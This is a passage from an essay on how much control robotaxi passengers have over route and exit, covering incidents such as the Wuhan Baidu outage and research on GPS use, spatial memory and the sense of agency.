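A passenger can't authorise a car to speed, because the speed limit isn't hers to waive. A car that sped up after enough arguing would be treating the limit as her preference. Asking for route B is different, because both routes are legal and the left turns add little risk. The operator could reasonably let her choose the route while refusing to discuss the speed limit at all.

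Conversation can also weaken a passenger's control. Feng warns that a plausible explanation can change people's confidence in a car without making the car more competent. If the car tells the woman in a friendly voice that route A is best for her, she may agree even though the software has no information about the building. A more honest announcement would give the actual reason, which is that the operator's formula penalizes route B for two difficult left turns.

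### When a passenger may get out

When a taxi passenger asks to get out, the driver weighs the urgency of the request against the danger of stopping there. A robotaxi has no driver, so somebody or something else has to make that judgement. The passenger may smell smoke, feel sick, be afraid of the person beside her or have changed her mind. Smoke justifies stopping almost anywhere. In most other cases, stopping at once could put her in more danger than continuing, because drivers on a fast road don't expect a stationary car in their lane and a bridge may have no pavement.

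The rider's age may matter too. Waymo accepts riders as young as 13 in Nashville with a parent's permission. A 13-year-old may misjudge the traffic when she asks to get out, but she may also have noticed a danger that nobody outside the car can see. Refusing all such requests from children would protect them from the traffic but not from other dangers.

Operators have compromised by letting passengers request a stop without controlling exactly when it happens. In a Zoox, the passenger presses "Pull Over" on the touchscreen or contacts support, and staff speak to her to confirm the request. According to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), the car then stops at the earliest safe opportunity, which may not be immediately. She can open the doors with an emergency handle if staff tell her to leave at once or she can't reach support. If the car stops unexpectedly, she is supposed to stay in her seat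 with her belt on until it moves again or support contacts her. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* also tells riders to stay inside after an unexpected stop unless they receive other instructions. This advice is sensible on a freeway, as long as support staff respond.

A passenger may have a way out without realising it. The Daily Dot reported on riders who said that a Waymo had kept them inside and that they got out only after threatening to livestream on social media. Waymo disputed this, saying that pulling the door handle twice always opens the door and that the riders themselves had pressed the button that made the car pull over, on a 30 mph road with a sidewalk. If Waymo is right, the riders could have opened the door but didn't know how.

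The woman in the hypothetical ride would get little help from a pull-over button, because it would let her leave the car but not give it an instruction. If she pressed it after the car had turned into route A, she might have to get out near the building she wanted to avoid. If she pressed it before the turn, she would be on foot partway across town. Waymo's terms also forbid using the button for anything except getting out early, so she couldn't use it to make the car wait while she sorted out the route.

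### Incidents in which passengers lost control

Mike Johns was on his way to the airport in Phoenix when his Waymo began circling a parking lot. *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (Lake, 2025) reported in January 2025 that a video showed customer service could do little to stop it. Johns could talk to a person but had no quick way to stop the car, so his instructions did not work and he could not get out. ABC Action News' *Airline passenger gets stuck in self-driving taxi as it drove in circles* reported that he still caught his flight and that Waymo said the delay was five minutes. The company told Ars Technica that its support agent had helped start the manoeuvres that ended the circling. Johns said he never received an explanation for it.

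Sometimes a passenger is in danger because the car won't move. Jalopnik reported on people who were threatened and harassed in driverless taxis and felt powerless to protect themselves. A robotaxi shouldn't drive into a pedestrian, so somebody can hold it in place by standing in front of it. A human driver might reverse, edge around him or decide that the danger justifies driving towards him. Waymo tells riders who feel threatened to call 911, and says that the car may stay where it is until the police arrive. Unlocked doors don't help a passenger much when the person she fears is outside. She would need a way to get the car moving, but a button that made it push past people could kill somebody if she misjudged the situation. A safer design might let her alert remote staff, who could look for a clear way to back out, but it would work only if they answered within seconds.

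Remote help is least dependable when many cars need it at once. After the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo said that its cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and that a surge of these requests had caused delays. Passengers could not give this confirmation themselves, so they had no way to instruct a waiting car to proceed, though most of those stuck on ordinary city streets could presumably get out and walk. *Waymo is working on a Google Gemini-powered in-car AI assistant* mentions that Waymo prepared a software update in response.

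A more frightening failure happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu stopped at the same time, some on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, as Gioino (2026) reported. The police blamed a suspected system failure. Nobody reported injuries, but videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind, according to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Those collisions show why a robotaxi shouldn't simply stop wherever it is when something goes wrong.

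Whether passengers could get out depended largely on where their cars had stopped. One car stopped after turning a corner, and a message on its screen said staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, even after the passenger pressed the SOS button, but the door opened and the passenger left, The Republic reported. A man named Lu was stuck for nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road, with large trucks passing on both sides, so an open door would have been little help. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes his video, in which his calls to the number on the rear-seat screen repeatedly disconnected. Another passenger needed half an hour to reach a representative, and a third complained that staff offered "useless platitudes", according to Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* (2026).

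Baidu had no immediate comment. The Chinese government suspended new licences for driverless cars and required local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) called the Wuhan outage the second mass robotaxi failure in under four months and blamed the cars' dependence on central computer systems.

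Such failures also make it harder for a passenger to know what she is agreeing to. She may accept a small risk of a breakdown because she expects somebody to come quickly. Waymo has told riders that if a car can't continue, its roadside team will arrive within a few minutes and drive them to their destination. That may be realistic for one car. But suppose 100 cars stop at once and the operator has ten crews, each needing 20 minutes per car. The last passengers would wait 200 minutes, and the average wait would be 110 minutes. For a passenger to judge the risk properly, the operator would have to tell her how long help takes both when only her car stops and when the whole fleet does.

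## What repeated delegation does to skill and the sense of control

A passenger stranded on a ring road knows she has lost control of her trip for an hour or two. Repeated delegation might have more gradual effects, even when every ride goes smoothly. If a passenger takes 100 trips a year, software will choose her route a thousand times in ten years. She may get worse at choosing routes herself, or at making decisions in general, and she may stop feeling that where she goes is up to her.

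### The erosion argument

The fear that habitual delegation wears away self-governance rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governing oneself takes certain abilities, such as working out how to get what one wants.
2. People keep these abilities only by practising them.
3. A person who delegates a decision misses a chance to practise.
4. So a person who delegates habitually becomes less able to govern herself.

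The first premise is about what self-governance is, and most theories accept some version of it. Raz, for example, made abilities of this kind one of his conditions for autonomy. The second and third are empirical, so evidence could refute them. The Cosmos Institute's *Autonomy or Empire* includes the second in its account of autonomy, which it describes as a capacity that people develop through practice and have to defend against deterioration. Its examples include diners who go only to the highest-rated restaurants, but it offers no evidence that their judgement gets worse.

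The third premise depends on what the person would otherwise have done. A woman who switches to robotaxis loses practice at finding her way if she used to drive across town from memory, but loses little if she used to follow an app's directions or ride in an ordinary taxi.

Navigation is a good test of the argument because people have been leaving it to devices for years. In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger discuss it as a case of deskilling, in which people lose a skill because a device does the work for them.

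### Satnavs and spatial memory

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 adults aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS navigation, then had everyone explore two virtual mazes without it. In one maze, eight paths led out from a central platform, with mountains, trees and boulders in the background. Participants collected objects from four of the paths and then had to find the objects in the other four. They could do this by remembering where the paths lay relative to the landmarks or by memorising a sequence of paths. Afterwards they drew a map of the maze.

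People with more GPS experience drew slightly worse maps (a correlation of −0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). GPS experience accounted for only about 5% of the variation in map drawing (the square of the correlation). Dahmani and Bohbot also asked how much people relied on GPS and how dependent on it they felt. Of the 33 correlations between these three GPS measures and performance in the mazes, nine were statistically significant, and all nine linked more GPS use or dependence to worse performance.

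Three years later, 13 of the 50 participants came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in map drawing (−0.52).

These correlations could arise because people with poor spatial memory use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot think this unlikely, because people who had used GPS for more hours did not rate their sense of direction any lower. But the self-ratings were a poor guide to ability. They were not significantly related to performance in the eight-path maze, and in the other maze people who rated themselves highly did worse on one of the tests. A third factor could also explain the correlations. Someone who takes little interest in her surroundings might use GPS a lot and notice few landmarks without thinking that her sense of direction was bad. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a small follow-up.

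Later research gives their claim only partial support. In *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), Miola, Muffato and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18. GPS use correlated with slightly poorer knowledge of places (−0.18) and a lower self-rated sense of direction (−0.25). For wayfinding (finding and following a route), the combined correlation was 0.07, with a margin of error wide enough to include moderate harm or moderate benefit. Most of the wayfinding studies tested people while they were using GPS, so they are weak evidence of how the same people would manage without it. Miola and colleagues judged that about 69% of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias. They suspect that cause runs in both directions, with poor navigators using GPS more and then getting even less practice.

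Their review also covers six experiments that compared people exploring a place with GPS to people using something else, such as a paper map. Afterwards, the GPS users knew the place less well in two experiments and better in two, and the other two found no difference. Even if the GPS users had done worse in all six, that would have shown only that people learn less about a place when a device guides them through it. A passenger who never learned the streets around her dentist's office may still be able to learn them.

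Larger studies have found little link between GPS use and unaided navigation ability. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation performance*, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) had 817 American adults play a phone game in which they studied a map, closed it and then steered a boat to several places. Players who relied heavily on GPS took routes about as short as everyone else's, and the sample was large enough to detect even a small effect. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025) studied 895 drivers aged 65 and over. Frequent satnav users had less confidence in their ability to find their way but did no worse on the tests. In *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026) followed 217 people in Canada and Australia for two weeks and found no link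 between their use of Google Maps and their spatial orientation.

An experiment that changed people's habits for several years would be better evidence about cause, but the closest study here lasted three months. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018), in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*, asked 17 people to navigate with GPS glasses for at least three hours a week, while 16 others walked without GPS. The glasses had no effect on navigation ability. Brain scans suggested a weaker connection between the hippocampus, a region involved in spatial memory, and some other regions, but Fajnerová and colleagues call this result exploratory. They didn't assign people to the two groups at random.

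Losing a navigation aid can make people navigate worse even if their underlying ability is intact. In *Get the unbalance right* (2026), Florean, Stragà and colleagues had people plan short routes through several places on a map. In one experiment, some participants started with visual aids, such as marks on the places they had to visit, and then had to plan without them. They took nearly two minutes longer per map than before, and were also slower than people who had never had the aids. Florean and colleagues think these participants struggled to switch from a visual method to one that relies more on memory. They slowed down after only a little practice with the aids, so years of disuse can't be the cause. A regular robotaxi passenger might similarly do badly on the first day the service is down and be fine a week later. Florean and colleagues call concerns about long-term harm "mainly speculative".

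### From finding the way to judging for oneself

Even if satnavs do damage spatial memory, the erosion argument still has to show that the damage extends beyond navigation. Its first premise is most plausible for abilities such as knowing what one cares about and weighing reasons. A woman who is hopeless with maps can still know exactly which building she wants to avoid, and why. The evidence for the second premise is weak and concerns landmarks and mazes. None of these studies tested whether heavy GPS users became worse at choosing a job or standing up to a pushy salesman.

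Wayfinding does matter to self-governance in a narrower way. The woman in the hypothetical ride has to recognise in time that the car is heading for route A to get around the reroute. If she had stopped learning the streets years ago, she would care just as much about the building but might not notice until the car was passing it. Local knowledge helps a passenger check on her delegate, as a little bookkeeping helps a client check on her accountant. This knowledge would matter much less if an app let her enter the address once.

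The consequences of device failure also matter. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of the Inuit, who traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrift patterns and the sky. A GPS device may suggest a direct route that is unsafe, and a traveller who depends on it too heavily could die if it breaks. A robotaxi passenger who has to get out halfway across Phoenix can usually check her phone or ask someone for directions.

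In Morrissey and colleagues' study, older drivers with poor wayfinding ability who used a satnav drove more than those who didn't. The study can't show that the satnav was the reason, but people who are afraid of getting lost may well make more trips if they don't have to find the way themselves.

### How researchers measure the feeling of control

A passenger could keep all her abilities and still feel that things merely happen to her. Psychologists use "sense of agency" to mean the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. This feeling usually accompanies real control, but either can occur without the other. For example, a small child with a toy steering wheel in the back seat may feel that she is driving.

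Researchers can measure people's sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, by asking about it directly or by having them estimate the delay between a movement and its effect. People perceive the same delay as shorter after a deliberate movement than after an involuntary one, which is called intentional binding. Researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

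Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both methods in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise watched a simulated aircraft follow its flight path. It needed a new heading whenever another aircraft got in the way. At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose the heading, entered it and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level, the computer chose the heading. At the third, the computer also entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the participant just watched. A message reported the result 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command took effect, and the participant estimated the delay.

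With each step up in automation, the estimates got longer and participants rated themselves as less of a cause of the manoeuvre. The third level is the most like a robotaxi ride, which the passenger starts with a tap. Participants pressed the same button at the first three levels, but they felt less responsible for the result when the computer had chosen the heading. Choosing an action, as well as carrying it out, seems to contribute to the sense of agency. However, the sample was tiny, and the participants were supervising an aircraft, which is quite different from answering messages in the back of a car.

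More automation can sometimes strengthen a person's sense of control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had people follow a moving target with a joystick while a computer did part of the work. Their sense of agency increased with the computer's share and began to fall only when that share exceeded 90%. A person may feel more in control when a machine helps her succeed, as long as she is still doing something herself. A robotaxi passenger does none of the steering, so this experiment gives little reason to expect her to feel in control of the car.

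Who programs or operates the machine may also matter. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey about household robots, found that people's sense of agency fell more when a third party programmed or operated the robot than when the robot acted by itself. If this holds for cars, passengers might object more to the operator's penalty for left turns than to the automation. But the survey had only 21 participants, all under 35 and recruited through one American university.

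### What robotaxi passengers report

*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) reports that riders felt a greater sense of agency than they did with a human driver. They could turn down the volume or the heating without asking permission, and they could choose a colour for the car to display as it came to collect them. The paper also lists the absence of last-minute changes among the advantages of robotaxis, although rerouting could itself count as a last-minute change.

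A robotaxi rider who can customize the cabin and the car's appearance may feel more in control than in an ordinary taxi while having less say over the route. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on people and machines, describes an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most actions to choose from. An operator can offer passengers a large choice of songs without letting them choose the route.

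*Future Path Presentation to Passengers of an Autonomous Wheelchair Using Vibrotactile Feedback* cites research in which passengers of an automated wheelchair showed fewer physical signs of stress when they could see what it was about to do. The planned route on a robotaxi's screen may reassure passengers for the same reason, but seeing the route does not by itself let them refuse a turn.

Some surveys use "control" in a different sense. In *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, "perceived behavioral control" mainly means a person's confidence that she can use an automated car. A passenger could score highly on that measure and still feel she had no influence over the route.

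### Whether a small adjustment gives real control

Passengers might accept the software's choices more readily if they could change them a little. People often abandon an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies in which participants earned money for accurate forecasts and could use either their own or those of an algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to use the imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they did better as a result. This held even when they could make only very limited changes.

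Letting passengers make a small adjustment might persuade them to rely on software that really does find better routes. An operator could also use the adjustment cynically, to keep passengers happy while changing almost nothing. Some possible settings for the hypothetical ride show the difference.

| What the passenger can set | Score of route A | Score of route B | Route the car takes |
|---|---|---|---|
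| Nothing | **17** | 18 | A |
| Music and temperature | **17** | 18 | A |
| Up to 0.25 minutes off the penalty for each left turn | **17** | 17.5 | A |
| Five extra minutes for a street she names | 22 | **18** | B |

*Scores in minutes, with the lower one in bold. The passenger uses each setting as far as it goes.*

The third setting can change the car's choice, for example on a trip where the better route had two left turns and scored only 0.4 minutes worse than the other. But it can't keep this passenger away from the building, however satisfying it is to use. If the operator advertised it as "choose your own route", she would have good reason to feel deceived.

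The fourth setting gives her control over the thing she cares about, but it might not make her feel much in control. She could enter the address once, forget about it and not notice for ten years that her cars never go down that street. Her sense of agency is therefore a poor measure of how far she governs her route. It still has some value, since feeling helpless is unpleasant, and a passenger who feels she has no influence may stop trying to use the influence she has.

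### Driving as a skill worth keeping

Matthew Crawford, a philosopher and mechanic, makes a broader case against automated driving in *Why We Drive* (2020). "To drive is to exercise one's skill at being free," Crawford writes, as quoted in Mind Matters' *The Political Case Against Self-Driving Cars*. Driving also involves mutual trust, because drivers at a busy junction have to read one another's intentions and count on one another to give way. Mind Matters also quotes a review by the philosopher John Gray, who argues that surroundings designed to remove danger weaken abilities essential to being human.

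Crawford argues persuasively that people who love driving would lose something if they gave it up, but it is less clear that they would lose self-governance. A man who stops playing the piano loses a skill and a pleasure, but he still runs his own life. Cyclists at the same junctions and pedestrians on a crowded pavement also practise mutual trust, just as drivers do.

Many people have never driven, and nobody would say that a New Yorker without a licence can't govern herself. For people who are unable to drive, a robotaxi adds to what they can do alone. Crawford could reply that driving is one of several good ways to exercise freedom. That is reasonable, but it makes the loss of driving much less serious for anyone who has other ways. People who never drove are also an imperfect test of the erosion argument, which is about losing an ability one already has.

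A better test is someone who has taken a taxi to work every day for thirty years, leaving the choice of streets to the driver thousands of times. If this habit damaged judgement in general, she ought to be worse than her colleagues at managing her money or choosing her friends. That would be very surprising, though the navigation studies don't cover it. One important difference from a robotaxi passenger is that she could always ask the driver to avoid a street. Even if she rarely did, she had some practice at noticing what she wanted and saying so.

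People have also given up many skills without regret. Most people today can't harness a horse or use a slide rule, and they don't seem to run their lives any worse for it. The lack of regret proves little by itself, because someone whose judgement had declined might not notice. But these skills were mostly means to ends that people can now reach in other ways, and anyone who wants to learn them still can.

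Choosing streets is a similar skill for most passengers. The ability to notice when an arrangement no longer suits them, and to object, is different because people need it whatever they have delegated. They can practise it at work and at home, so robotaxis alone are unlikely to destroy it, but they may weaken it where the cars are concerned. A passenger who can't refuse a street has little reason to look at the map, and by the time an operator adds a button for refusing one, she may have lost the habit of checking whether she needs it.
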